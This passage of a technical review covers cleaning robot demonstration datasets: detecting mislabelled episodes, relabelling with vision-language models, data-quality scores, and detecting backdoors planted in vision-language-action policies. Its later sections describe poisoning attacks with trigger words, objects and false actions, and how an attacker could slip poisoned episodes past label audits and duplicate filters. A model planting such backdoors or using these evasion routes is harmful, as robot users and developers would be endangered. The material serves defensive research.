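Those scores would be less useful in a dataset with few errors. Suppose 200 of 10,000 episodes have wrong instructions, and the detector is right 90% of the time on both good and bad episodes. It flags 180 bad episodes and 980 good ones, so about five in six flags are false alarms. At 74% accuracy, it would flag more than 2,500 good episodes.

### Comparing an episode with its neighbours

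Holk and colleagues check each episode's label against the labels of similar episodes in the dataset. If an episode labelled "open the drawer" closely resembles 30 others, most of them labelled "close the drawer", its label is probably wrong. Their method, Multimodal Probabilistic Fusion (MMPF), makes this comparison separately for each camera and for the robot's joint data, then combines the results.

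A network first turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar recordings close together. Holk and colleagues used an existing NVIDIA video model for the camera footage. They found no comparable general-purpose model for joint data, so they trained a small model on the dataset under audit. It learned to fill in missing movements and to tell forward motion from reversed motion. They trained it without task labels, so wrong labels could not affect it.

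For each source $m$, MMPF finds the 30 nearest episodes and computes a weighted vote for every task $y$:

$$p_m^{\text{near}}(y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,\mathbf{1}[\tilde y_j=y]}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_j=e^{-d_j/\sigma_m}$$

Here $\tilde y_j$ is the label of neighbour $j$, $d_j$ is its distance and $\sigma_m$ is the average distance between episodes. Close neighbours count for more. The method also compares the episode's embedding $z_m$ with $\mu_{y,m}$, the average embedding of all episodes labelled $y$:

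$$p_m^{\text{avg}}(y)\propto e^{-\lVert z_m-\mu_{y,m}\rVert/\tau_m}$$

The constant $\tau_m$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The neighbours capture fine differences but can mislead when data are sparse, while the averages are steadier and cruder. MMPF multiplies the two and takes the square root, so a task needs support from both:

$$p_m(y)\propto\sqrt{p_m^{\text{near}}(y)\;p_m^{\text{avg}}(y)}$$

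In practice, a tiny constant keeps a task with no votes from scoring exactly zero.

A camera with a blocked view will spread its probability over many tasks. MMPF therefore gives each source a weight based on its entropy $H$, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the $C$ possible tasks:

$$r_m=1-\frac{H(p_m)}{\log C}$$

The weight is 1 if a source points to a single task and 0 if it favours none. The last step multiplies the sources together, each raised to the power of its weight:

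$$p(y)\propto\prod_m p_m(y)^{r_m}$$

If the most probable task differs from the written label, MMPF flags the episode and proposes that task as the correction.

In an invented example, an episode labelled "open the drawer" shows the robot closing it. The scene camera shows the drawer clearly, but the wrist camera shows mostly the handle, which looks much the same in both tasks.

| Source | "Close" from neighbours | "Close" from averages | Combined | Weight |
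|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera | 90% | 80% | 86% | 0.41 |
| Wrist camera | 25% | 30% | 27% | 0.15 |

Multiplying the weighted sources gives "close" a probability of 64%, so MMPF flags the label. It would do so without the weights too, because the scene camera's evidence for "close" is stronger than the wrist camera's evidence for "open". The weights can change the result when a third source is added. If the joint data favour "open" as strongly as the wrist camera does, multiplication without weights favours "open" by 7 to 6, and the wrong label is not flagged. With the weights, the result still favours "close" by about 1.5 to 1.

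### How many errors the audit finds

Holk and colleagues tested MMPF on two sets of real recordings after giving 30% of the episodes a random wrong label. One set has 1,260 demonstrations of simple steps, such as moving to a mug or picking up a sheet of paper. The other has 2,980 demonstrations of putting a bottle in a box or a mug in a marked place.

MMPF was compared with three ways of finding label errors. Confident learning trains a classifier to predict the label and flags labels to which the classifier gives a low probability. Retrieval measures how well the video's embedding matches the instruction's. LEMoN looks for neighbours among both the recordings and the labels. All three used the same video embeddings as MMPF.

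The table gives each method's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged episodes that are bad) with recall (the share of bad episodes flagged). The last column shows how often policies succeeded on LIBERO's Goal suite after training without the flagged episodes.

| Method | F1, simple steps | F1, bottle and mug | F1, LIBERO Goal | Policy success, LIBERO Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
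| No cleaning | – | – | – | 58.7% |
| Confident learning | 78.3 | 66.8 | 52.2 | 62.8% |
| Retrieval | 79.9 | 54.9 | 71.6 | 66.0% |
| LEMoN | 77.5 | 60.9 | 53.7 | 45.3% |
| MMPF | 94.3 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 77.5% |

The bottle-and-mug score understates how well MMPF finds wrong labels, because the score also covers the 10% of episodes in which the operator had neglected the head camera. MMPF caught 99.2% of the wrong labels but only 30% of the camera faults. It flags a recording as faulty when a source has a very low weight. A stricter cut-off raised the share of camera faults caught to 77.8%, while precision fell only from 99.9% to 97.3%.

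Weighting the sources may contribute less to label detection than Holk and colleagues suggest. Removing the weighting lowered F1 on this set from 91.8 to 89.4. But with the weighting and a cut-off of zero for faulty recordings, recall was 81.3%, barely above the 81.0% without any weighting. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from detecting bad camera footage.

On the bottle-and-mug set, confident learning also comes closer to MMPF when the two are judged by how they rank episodes. Given one mislabelled and one correct episode drawn at random, confident learning ranks the mislabelled one as more suspicious 99.6% of the time, against 99.9% for MMPF. The large gap in F1 must therefore come mainly from the threshold each method uses to flag episodes. A team that has time to check episodes by hand, starting with the most suspicious, might do almost as well with the older method on similar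 data. On the Goal suite, however, confident learning ranked such pairs correctly only 77.7% of the time, compared with 99.2% for MMPF.

### What cleaner labels do for the policy

The 95% intervals for the Goal suite do not overlap, so chance variation between the three training runs does not explain the gain. On the Spatial suite, success rose from 70.3% to 76.7%, but the intervals overlap widely. Cleaning did not help on the Long suite (51.0% before and 51.2% after) or on the Object suite.

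A poor audit can do more harm than the errors it is meant to remove. Success on the Long suite fell from 51.0% to 17.0% after cleaning with LEMoN, probably because the method discarded many correct episodes.

When Holk and colleagues asked the policies for a different object in a familiar scene, MMPF reduced wrong-object grasps from 40.3% to 14.3%. Confident learning, a simpler method, achieved much of that reduction, lowering them to 19.6%. Task success rose from 15.0% to 30.8% with one method and 30.9% with the other. The policies still failed more than two thirds of the time after cleaning, so accurate labels alone did not make them follow instructions reliably.

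One reason is that a policy can ignore the instruction when the images already reveal the task. *CAST* expresses how much the words add as the mutual information between action $a$ and instruction $\ell$, given the observation $o$:

$$I(a;\ell\mid o)$$

If every kitchen scene in the data contains one task, the instruction adds almost no information about the action beyond what the image shows, however accurate the labels are. *CAST* adds this information by pairing the same images with several instructions, each with a different action. For a robot that drove straight down a walkway, a vision-language model might propose "turn right at the orange table", and a simpler policy then generates the turn. Training on the extra data improved performance by 27% in navigation tests, with a similar gain in picking and placing objects. Because the added motions are synthetic, someone has to check that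 each one fits its instruction.

### Removing or relabelling

After an audit flags an episode, the developer can either delete it, or keep the motion and correct the words. Holk and colleagues tried both on the set of simple steps, running each trained π0.5 policy 80 times on a real robot.

| Treatment | Successful runs | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 of 80 | 73.8% | 63–82% |
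| MMPF, flagged episodes removed | 63 of 80 | 78.8% | 69–86% |
| MMPF, flagged episodes relabelled | 72 of 80 | 90.0% | 82–95% |

The difference between removal and no cleaning is four runs, which could easily be luck. The evidence for relabelling is stronger, although its interval still touches the one for no cleaning. These intervals reflect only chance in the 80 runs, so a second policy trained on the same data might score differently.

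Relabelling may work better than removal because it keeps the motion in a mislabelled episode, which is still good. When 30% of labels are wrong, even a perfect audit that deletes every bad episode discards 30% of the demonstrations. The loss showed most in placing objects, the hardest step, where success was 50% without cleaning, 40% after removal and 65% after relabelling, although each figure comes from only 20 runs. Confident learning also did better with relabelling, with 85.0% success over all the steps compared with 67.5% after removal.

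The correction has to be right, or the repair replaces one wrong instruction with another. On the bottle-and-mug data, MMPF proposed the right task for 97.9% of the errors it detected, compared with 67.2% for confident learning. If an audit found all 300 bad labels in a set of 1,000 episodes, corrections at those rates would leave about six wrong labels with MMPF and 98 with confident learning. Policies trained after relabelling with MMPF succeeded in 77.5% of runs, compared with 60.0% after relabelling with confident learning and 62.5% without cleaning. Each success rate comes from 40 runs and has an interval about 25 to 30 points wide.

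As with hijacked videos, correcting the instruction doesn't make a dangerous motion safe, so relabelling suits episodes where there is reason to trust everything except the instruction. When a whole upload looks suspicious, removing it is safer.

### Writing new labels with a vision-language model

MMPF can only choose among labels already in the dataset, so it can't repair a collection in which every instruction is "lerobot_test". For such data, developers now use vision-language models to write instructions from the recordings.

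Fang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B, a publicly available model, 12 evenly spaced frames from each working camera together with the original instruction. They asked it to write a command, of random length between 5 and 25 words, that described everything the arm did. Across their robot datasets, the number of distinct instructions rose from 71,121 to 146,485. In the community SO-100 and SO-101 data, it rose from 707 to 16,205. These counts measure variety, not accuracy, because they include any distinct instruction, even a wrong one.

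In *Vision-Language-Action Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o annotate episodes from three frames each. They judged 95.4% of the annotations correct when the prompt included the human instruction. Without it, the figure was 45.0% on a sample of 100 episodes. In one case, GPT-4o mistook the robot's arm for a bread roll. In about a tenth of the annotations, it reversed the order of events, which could lead it to describe a closing drawer as opening.

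Yang and colleagues blame these mistakes on poor images and the model's weak grasp of time. Three frames also give little information about movement. A newer model with 12 frames from several cameras should make fewer of these mistakes, but a wrong instruction may still mislead it. The original instruction helped in the test because it was correct. In a dataset that needs repair, some of the originals are wrong, and Fang and colleagues' prompt presents the original to the model as the task. The model might correct a false instruction or write a fluent paraphrase of it. Yang and colleagues compared only a correct instruction with none, so their results don't show which is more likely.

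More recent figures are better. In *Action Intent as a Bridge* (2026), reviewers accepted 290 of 300 instructions (96.7%) that a vision-language model had written for videos of people doing tasks by hand. The model named the direction of a movement correctly only 82.4% of the time, which the paper attributes largely to motions that run along several axes at once and have no single right description. The 96.7% may not carry over to robot recordings, because human hands are much more common than robot arms in the videos that such models learn from.

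Current datasets are so large that even a small error rate produces many bad episodes. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a corpus of more than 100,000 hours, cut into segments of equal length and captioned with Qwen3.5-27B. If 3.3% of those captions were wrong, they would cover about 3,300 hours. Each caption describes how the gripper and the objects changed within its segment, so a segment doesn't get a caption written for a different interval. Wu and colleagues also label their data automatically, but limit the newer Qwen3.6-27B to 18 categories of action, such as "open", "close" and "pour". A closed list makes errors easier to count and compare, though the model can still choose the wrong category.

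Developers also relabel episodes that were already correct to get more training value from them. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) uses a vision-language model to split each trajectory at its sub-goals and label the pieces. Each split can introduce a mismatch between the label and the movement. If the model places the boundary a second late, the piece labelled "pick up the cup" also includes the start of the next movement.

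### Limits of the audit

MMPF needs a fixed list of tasks with many episodes under each label. After Fang and colleagues' relabelling, each distinct instruction covered only about two episodes on average, too few for a vote among 30 neighbours. A team that wants accurate and varied instructions could audit the original task labels, then generate paraphrases and store them alongside the labels. Holk and colleagues suggest extending MMPF to group instructions by meaning, but have not yet tested this.

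All the wrong labels in these experiments are artificial. Holk and colleagues used the same video embeddings to choose which LIBERO labels to corrupt and to look for the corrupted ones. They acknowledge that this helps explain why every correction on LIBERO was right. The random errors in the real recordings are a fairer test, but people and labelling models make systematic errors. If a model reverses the labels on most of the drawer episodes in a dataset, a mislabelled episode will have neighbours with the same mistake, and the vote will keep the wrong label. One LIBERO experiment concentrated the errors in groups of similar episodes, and F1 stayed above 90. But it corrupted only a fraction of each group, so it doesn't show what happens when wrong labels form a local majority.

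Holk and colleagues also tested only one error rate, 30%. The true rate in the large public collections is unknown, and a method that works well at 30% may raise too many false alarms if only 1% of labels are wrong.

None of the errors came from someone trying to avoid detection. Some poisoned demonstrations deliberately pair the user's instruction with the motion of another task. MMPF might detect a handful of these in a large dataset, since most of their neighbours would have other labels. But an attacker who uploaded a few dozen near-identical episodes with the same false label could make them one another's nearest neighbours, so that the false label wins the vote.

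## Do data-quality scores remove harmful demonstrations?

Filtering demonstrations by data-quality score often raises a policy's success rate, but it removes a harmful demonstration only if the harm also shows up as erratic motion, lost time or failed trials. The developer ranks episodes by how useful they seem for training and drops the lowest-ranked ones, so an episode can be dropped even when its instruction is accurate.

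### Scores computed from the recordings

DemInf, a method by Hejna and colleagues, measures how consistently actions follow from states. It uses the mutual information between the two:

$$I(s;a)=H(a)-H(a\mid s)$$

The entropy $H(a)$ is high when the dataset contains many different actions, and $H(a\mid s)$ is low when the robot's state $s$ largely determines the next action $a$. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) explain in *SCIZOR* that an episode's score is its estimated contribution to the difference, $H(a) - H(a\mid s)$. Episodes score badly when the operator hesitates and corrects at random, because this makes the actions harder to predict. They may also score badly when the operator uses a good technique that nobody else uses.

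SCIZOR scores moments within an episode, so it can delete a failed grasp and keep the successful second attempt. A network looks at two images from moments two seconds apart and estimates how long a typical demonstration would take to get from one to the other. The score is

$$V=T-T_p$$

where $T$ is the time that passed and $T_p$ is the estimated progress, also in seconds. If the robot spends two seconds on half a second's worth of progress, $V$ is 1.5. SCIZOR deletes the moments that score highest, along with clips whose images and actions nearly duplicate another clip's.

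Zhang and colleagues tested it on RoboMimic (simulated tasks with demonstrations by people of differing skill), a selection from Open X-Embodiment, and Sirius-Fleet, a set of 1,500 real-robot runs in which people stepped in to correct a policy.

| Dataset | Share removed | Rise in success over all data |
|---|---|---|
| RoboMimic | 29.6% | 5.4 points |
| Open X-Embodiment selection | 15.8% | 8.1 points |
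| Sirius-Fleet | 7.9% | 32.9 points |

On average, success was 16.1 points higher after SCIZOR's deletions than after deleting the same share at random, so the choice of what to delete mattered. SCIZOR chose its deletion thresholds by trying several on the RoboMimic and Open X-Embodiment data, which makes those two gains slightly optimistic. It did not tune them on Sirius-Fleet, where the gain was largest. SCIZOR also beat DemInf by 19.2 points on Sirius-Fleet, but it did not beat DemInf on RoboMimic, where quality differs mostly between whole episodes.

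### Scores based on the robot's own attempts

A demonstration can succeed because a person is good at a technique that the robot copies badly. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, give the example of picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. Their method, Demo-SCORE, trains a policy on every episode, runs it at several stages of training and records which runs succeed. A small classifier then learns to estimate, from the robot's own state (such as its joint positions), the probability $q(s_t)$ that a moment belongs to a successful run. A demonstration's score is the average over its $T$ moments:

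$$\bar q=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}q(s_t)$$

Demo-SCORE drops demonstrations that score below the average for the robot's own runs.

Chen and colleagues tested Demo-SCORE on a simulated arm that had to fit a square nut over a peg. They mixed a skilled person's demonstrations with scripted ones that gripped the nut differently, and all the demonstrations succeeded. Demo-SCORE removed 16% to 67% of the episodes, depending on the mixture, and the trained policies' average success rate rose from 79.9% to 94.4%. On a physical two-armed robot, success rose by 15 to 40 percentage points across four tasks, with 30 trials for each policy. Demo-SCORE's classifier rejected demonstrations that grasped a strawberry from above or a pen by the edge of its cap, faults that a human reviewer could easily overlook.

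The method needs a policy that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. It may also narrow the range of situations the policy has seen, so Chen and colleagues recommend it for the last stage of training rather than for pre-training.

### What if this episode counted slightly less?

CUPID and QoQ use influence functions to estimate an episode's effect on the policy without retraining it. Influence functions predict how the trained model would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight.

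Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters after training and $L$ the average loss over $n$ episodes. Training ends where the slope of $L$ is zero. Now give episode $\xi$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises $L+\varepsilon\,\ell_\xi$, where $\ell_\xi$ is the loss on that episode. The parameters shift by some $\Delta\theta$ until the slope of the new total is zero. For a small shift, this means

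$$H\,\Delta\theta+\varepsilon\,g_\xi\approx 0$$

Here $g_\xi$ is the gradient of the episode's loss, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which describes how the slope of $L$ changes with the parameters. This $H$ is not the entropy in DemInf's formula. Solving for the shift gives $\Delta\theta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}g_\xi$.

Let $J$ be any measure of how well the policy performs. Multiplying its gradient by the shift and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the episode's influence:

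$$\Psi(\xi)=-\nabla_\theta J^{\top}H^{-1}g_\xi$$

Each episode starts with weight $1/n$, so removing episode $\xi$ means setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$, which changes $J$ by about $-\Psi(\xi)/n$. If the influence $\Psi(\xi)$ is negative, the policy should do better without the episode.

The estimate works in the drawer example, where the policy's output was 0.4 after training on 70 episodes of pulling and 30 of pushing. Let $J$ be that output, since the user wants a strong pull. The gradient for one pushing episode is $2(0.4+1)=2.8$ and the second derivative of the loss is 2, so the episode's influence is $-2.8/2=-1.4$. Removing it from the 100 episodes should raise the output by $1.4/100=0.014$. Retraining on the other 99 gives $41/99$, or about 0.414, as predicted.

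The estimate is less accurate for large groups of episodes. Summing the predictions for all 30 pushing episodes gives an output of 0.82 after their removal, but the true output is 1. For real networks, $H$ is also far too large to compute exactly. CUPID approximates it, and QoQ leaves it out.

### CUPID and QoQ in practice

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, choose $J$ to be the policy's average return, counting a successful trial as +1 and a failed one as −1. Nobody can differentiate this directly, since it depends on the physics of the scene. They estimate it from $m$ trials of the trained policy:

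$$\hat\Psi(\xi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}R_r\left[-\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau_r)^{\top}H^{-1}g_\xi\right]$$

$R_r$ is the return of trial $r$, and $\log p_\theta(\tau_r)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the actions the robot took in that trial. The bracketed term estimates how much more likely those actions would become if episode $\xi$ had more weight. An episode's score rises if it makes the robot's actions in successful trials more likely, and falls if it does the same for failed trials.

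For each of three tasks on a physical Franka arm, CUPID used 25 trials to score the data and another 25 to test each policy. It improved success at tying a figure-of-eight knot in a rope by 38% on average.

In another task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. In two thirds of the demonstrations the robot slid the bin, and in the rest it picked the bin up and moved it first. The team then shifted the weight inside the bin, which the cameras could not show, so that sliding became unreliable. The policy trained on all the data always slid the bin and failed every time. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on its selections succeeded in 84–88% of trials. DemInf rated the more varied pick-and-place episodes as lower quality, and the resulting policy kept sliding the bin. Demo-SCORE could not run because it had no successes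 to learn from.

The last task was to take a book from a shelf, sometimes with another book lying on top of it. Most demonstrations of a horizontal pull had a white background, so the policy often pulled horizontally when the background was white, and any book on top fell. CUPID raised success from 44% to 84% by removing episodes that reinforced this false link.

These tests mainly used small policies trained for one task. Agia and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 on data that CUPID had selected for a smaller policy, and π0 improved too. Selecting data with a smaller policy saves computing, because scoring a dataset with CUPID takes about as much computing as training the policy.

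QoQ, by Lee and colleagues, needs no trials of the trained policy if the developer can supply a small set $V$ of demonstrations showing the desired behaviour. It compares gradients. Let $\hat g(s,a)$ be the gradient for one recorded moment, scaled to length 1. The moment's score is its best match in the set:

$$\text{score}(s,a)=\max_{(s',a')\in V}\hat g(s',a')^{\top}\hat g(s,a)$$

QoQ scores each moment in a demonstration. A high score means that learning from that moment should help the policy reproduce at least one moment of desired behaviour. QoQ then averages the scores over each episode and keeps the episodes with the highest averages.

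Lee and colleagues tested QoQ with GR00T N1, a VLA model, on 60 successful and 40 failed attempts to grasp a banana. After selection, 83.6% of the recorded moments came from successful attempts, up from 58.7%. The policy trained on the selected data succeeded in 86.7% of runs, compared with 56.7% for the best competing selection method. The team had QoQ keep 60 episodes because they knew that 60 were good, but a team with unlabelled data would have to guess how many to keep. In the simulated can task, where half the attempts had failed, the policy trained on QoQ's selection had a 99.2% success rate, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method.

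Lee and colleagues also tested QoQ on 200 DROID episodes of robots moving pens and pencils, 67 of which were failures. QoQ separated successes from failures better than two competing methods, even though the rooms and camera angles varied. The test compared only the episodes each method selected, not policies trained on them.

### When scoring makes the policy worse

In May 2026, Sojib and colleagues compared DemInf and CUPID with a score that takes much less computation. They applied a Fourier transform to the gripper's path, which splits the movement into slow and fast oscillations, and added up the power at every frequency. A low total is supposed to indicate a smooth demonstration.

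The team removed half of each dataset and trained policies on the rest. The success rates below are averages over two simulated tasks, each with and without camera images. "Human ratings" means the team dropped the episodes with the lowest quality labels.

| Method | Mixed-skill operators | Non-expert operators | Time to rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 91% | 25% | – |
| Human ratings | 93% | 50% | – |
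| DemInf | 94% | 48% | about 5 hours |
| CUPID | 88% | 19% | about 6 hours |
| Spectral score | 94% | 55% | about 10 seconds |

Filtering with CUPID gave worse results than using all the data, perhaps partly because the team removed half the demonstrations. Agia and colleagues had found that on one of these tasks, placing a square nut on a peg, removing almost any demonstration hurt the policy. The amount removed cannot be the whole explanation, because DemInf and the spectral score also removed half and did better. The figures, which come from the developers of a competing method, do not include random removal, so it is unclear whether CUPID chose no better than chance or just less well than the other methods.

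The human ratings do not explain CUPID's result either. In the non-experts' nut task, the episodes that CUPID kept had an average rating of 2.50 out of 3, and those that DemInf kept averaged 2.48. Yet without camera images, the policy trained on CUPID's selection succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 66% for the policy trained on DemInf's. CUPID's selection may have lacked variety, even if its episodes were individually good.

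The success of the spectral score also needs a different explanation from the one its developers give. By Parseval's theorem, the total power over all frequencies is proportional to the sum of the squared positions. The score therefore depends much more on how long the episode lasts and how far the gripper is from the origin than on how much the gripper oscillates, unless the calculation includes a step that the published formula omits. Non-experts' episodes were longer, so the score may have worked partly by removing slow ones.

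DemInf's results on real robots were also uneven. In the microwave test with older adults, where the spectral score had raised average success from 15% to 38%, DemInf reached 27%. For one participant, DemInf lowered success from 35% to 15%. For another, it reached 35%, compared with 15% for the spectral score. With 20 runs per policy, differences of that size could be due to chance.

CUPID looks better when compared with random selection of the same number of demonstrations. In *TUCO*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations for each of three tasks, added 10 real ones and ran each policy 40 times on a physical robot.

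| Selection | Peg | Stacking cubes | Cupcake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 | 17.5% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 25.8% |
| Random 600 | 7.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% |
| Similar to successful runs | 5.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 38.3% |
| CUPID | 75.0% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| TUCO | 82.5% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 85.8% |

The similarity score, which ranks episodes by how closely their states resemble those of successful runs, did worse than random selection on two tasks. The gaps were only one run on the peg task and three on the cube task, so they could be luck. Still, a score that takes effort to compute and does no better than random selection on two of three tasks is a poor safeguard. Agia and colleagues also report that selecting data by plausible quality measures sometimes produces worse policies than selecting it at random.

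CUPID ranks each episode separately, so it can fill a dataset with near-copies of one useful demonstration. TUCO, by Zhu and colleagues, builds on CUPID by giving extra credit to an episode that supports successful runs in a different way from the episodes already chosen. This may address the cause of CUPID's poor results in the May comparison, but the two experiments differ too much to confirm it.

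### Successful but unsafe

The case against relying on these scores for safety rests on how they work rather than on experimental results. Demo-SCORE and CUPID learn from whether a trial completed the task, so they would count the dangerous cup handover as a full success.

Suppose a fast handover completes the task in 95% of runs but touches the person in 10%, while a slower one completes it in 90% and touches the person in 1%. With +1 for success and −1 for failure, the average returns are 0.90 and 0.80, so CUPID would tend to score demonstrations of the fast handover higher. If any contact counts as a failure, and contact happens only in runs that would otherwise have succeeded, the returns become 0.70 and 0.78, and demonstrations of the slower handover would tend to score higher.

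CUPID's formula allows this change, because $J$ can be any measure of what happens in a trial. Collecting the evidence is difficult, because someone has to detect contact or excessive force during the trials, and rare accidents may not occur in a small number of them. An accident that happens in 1% of trials has only a 22% chance of appearing at least once in 25. Demo-SCORE would need a further change, because its classifier uses only the robot's state and so gives the same arm movement the same score whether or not a person's hand is in the way.

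QoQ has no separate measure of danger. If the small set of desired demonstrations includes a risky shortcut, QoQ will give higher scores to other episodes that teach the same shortcut. A team can raise the scores of safer episodes by choosing the desired demonstrations for safety as well as success, but ten demonstrations cannot cover many hazards.

Scores based on recordings can penalise caution. When Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of episodes that SCIZOR had flagged, the most common faults were slow movement, failed manipulation and pauses. Slowing down beside a person, or waiting for a hand to move away, would look like one of these faults. SCIZOR assumes steady progress, which its developers acknowledge does not hold for tasks such as stirring or waiting for food to cook.

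SCIZOR removes some physically dangerous material. The flagged moments included dropped objects and collisions that stopped the arm. SCIZOR would be less likely to flag a collision that the operator pushed through without losing time.

Recoveries from near-accidents are at risk of removal because they are rare and often involve moving backwards. SCIZOR can in principle cut out a mistake and keep the correction that follows. But its published formula adds part of each moment's bad score to the moments after it, so the correction may be penalised too. DemInf has a related weakness, since an action that appears in only one or two episodes is hard to predict. Losing these episodes may not affect success rates in ordinary tests, so the loss might go unnoticed.

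### Clean trials and hidden triggers

CUPID found the unreliable bin-sliding demonstrations because its trials used the altered bin. With the ordinary bin, sliding might have worked well, leaving CUPID no basis for scoring those episodes low. A backdoor attack deliberately creates the same problem, since the harmful behavior is meant to appear only when the trigger is present.

The drawer policy pulls normally but pushes when the instruction contains an extra word. Slightly changing the planted episode's weight can affect only what the policy does when that word appears, so the episode's influence on trials without the word is exactly zero. CUPID would treat the episode as neutral and rank it above an unpoisoned demonstration that slightly harmed performance.

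In a real network, poisoned and clean episodes affect the same weights, so clean trials may carry some information about the poisoned episodes. Huang and colleagues found that the gradients of poisoned and clean episodes pointed in slightly opposing directions on average. QoQ also compares gradients, so it might give some poisoned episodes low scores. But it uses the best match at each moment, so a poisoned episode may still score well if it contains a long stretch of ordinary reaching and grasping that closely matches the clean examples.

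Scores that don't need trials would probably catch some attacks and miss others. The attack that froze smolVLA paired images from successful demonstrations with false actions. SCIZOR estimates progress from images alone, so it should score these episodes as normal. DemInf is more likely to catch them because it compares states with actions, and the false actions contradict what other demonstrators did in similar states. But if the trigger is an unusual object or starting position, the state is different too, and consistent poisoned actions would be easy to predict from it. DemInf might even rate those episodes highly.

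SCIZOR's duplicate filter could catch an attacker who uploads the same episode many times. But it is deliberately strict about what counts as a duplicate and removed only 0.3–4.5% of the data in the tests, so an attacker might avoid it by varying the copies slightly. Sojib and colleagues designed their score for honest human error and exclude deliberate attacks from its scope.

Filtering can also give poisoned episodes more influence, and Hu and colleagues suspected that TRIM did this. If filtering by a score removes half of 320 clean episodes but keeps all three poisoned ones, the poisoning rate rises from 0.93% to 1.84%. The policy could still do better in every clean test.

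## Can a planted backdoor be detected?

Simple checks can catch a crude backdoor before training, but competent demonstrations of the wrong task are harder to spot. Ordinary tests of the finished policy will usually miss both. Recent defences therefore monitor the policy while the robot is working. They have stopped most attacks with visual triggers, but they haven't been tested against attacks triggered by a word alone or by a starting position.

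### Screening episodes before training

Bühler and Schutera made each poisoned episode by repeating the first frame of a clean recording throughout, with the same commanded arm position at every step. In a real demonstration the arm moves and the images change, so a program that compares consecutive frames or looks for actions that never vary would find these episodes. The filter that Wu and colleagues use to discard nearly motionless episodes might have removed them without anyone suspecting an attack. SCIZOR should also give them poor scores, because a frozen video shows no progress.

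The same episodes contain two other clues. Their opening frame exactly matches that of a clean episode, which a duplicate check would reveal if the original is in the same collection. The trigger word is also rare, appearing in only three of 323 instructions. A list of rare words would be short for a single-task dataset but much longer for a community collection with thousands of distinct instructions, and it would miss a common trigger word such as "carefully". A better test is whether the episodes that contain a word also share an unusual motion.

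Other poisoned episodes have normal video but false actions. If each action specifies a small movement from the last position, a program can add up the actions and compare the total with the distance the gripper actually moved:

$$E_t=\left\lVert (p_t-p_0)-\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}a_i\right\rVert$$

Here $p_t$ is the recorded gripper position at step $t$, and $a_i$ is the action at step $i$. In an unaltered recording, $E_t$ should stay small except when the arm lags or pushes against something. Poison like SilentDrift's should make $E_t$ grow with each altered action, provided the attacker did not change the recorded positions. If the attacker did change them, a reviewer could still replay the positions over the video and look for a mismatch. Replaying the actions in a simulated copy of the scene is a stronger test, because the arm should miss the object.

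GoBA's demonstrations would pass all these checks. The operators picked up the box with the warning label, so the images, positions and actions agree, and only the instruction describes a different task. A label audit such as MMPF might flag a few such episodes, but could miss a large group that are consistent with one another.

Another approach is to convert each episode into learned features and look for outliers. This works best when the clean data are uniform. In a merged corpus, a clean dataset from an unusual laboratory may be more of an outlier than a poisoned copy of a common dataset. Poison may not stand out in a trained policy's features either. In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the features of trigger images formed a compact cluster right beside the normal ones. According to *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, a standard outlier detector caught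 96–98% of earlier attacks on SmolVLA but only 1–18% of newer ones.

### Testing the finished policy

A backdoored policy can pass any number of normal tests if none of them contains the trigger. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the BadVLA attack in simulation. The policies completed 94–99% of runs without the trigger, depending on the LIBERO suite, but failed all 2,000 runs with it.

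A tester might include the trigger by accident if it is an ordinary object. If it appears in one test scene in 500, a team that runs 120 tests has a 21% chance of including it at least once. Even then, one more failure would attract little attention in a policy like Bühler and Schutera's, which failed about half its normal runs.

The alternative is to search for the trigger deliberately. For words, this doesn't require a robot. A tester can take $n$ recorded moments, add a candidate word $w$ to each instruction and measure how much the predicted action chunk changes:

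$$D(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert \pi(o_i,\,w+\ell_i,\,s_i)-\pi(o_i,\,\ell_i,\,s_i)\right\rVert$$

One way to search for a trigger word is to add each candidate word to the instruction and run the policy. One prediction took about 107 milliseconds in Fu and colleagues' simulations. At that speed, testing each of 50,000 words at 100 moments would take about six days on one machine, and testing every pair of words would take more than 400 years.

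If the search tried the trigger, "!Imperio", on the smolVLA policy trained on three poisoned episodes, it would probably detect it, because the predicted movement collapses to a single arm position. But a word list taken from an English dictionary would probably not include "!Imperio". The trigger would be harder to detect in the policy trained on one poisoned episode, because it barely changed how well that policy's predictions matched the recordings. Some words that aren't triggers should also change the motion, so a large $D(w)$ is only a reason to look more closely.

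Searching for trigger objects is harder because their size and position matter as well as their appearance. GoBA's trigger, a packet of cookies, usually stopped working when its size changed. A tester needs a simulator or a real arm to search for trigger starting positions, since moving the joints also changes what a wrist camera sees. If the backdoor requires both a word and an object, testing either alone will not reveal it.

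Existing search methods come mainly from image classification, where a tester can look for a small change that pushes many images towards the same wrong label. A robot policy has no such label, and the correct action changes with every scene. Li, Fu and colleagues tried two of these methods, UNICORN and BTI-DBF, on two backdoored robot policies. The attacks succeeded in 93% of trials without a defence, 71% with UNICORN and 58% with BTI-DBF. The trigger was a checkerboard covering a tenth of the camera's view, so a less conspicuous one would probably be harder to find.

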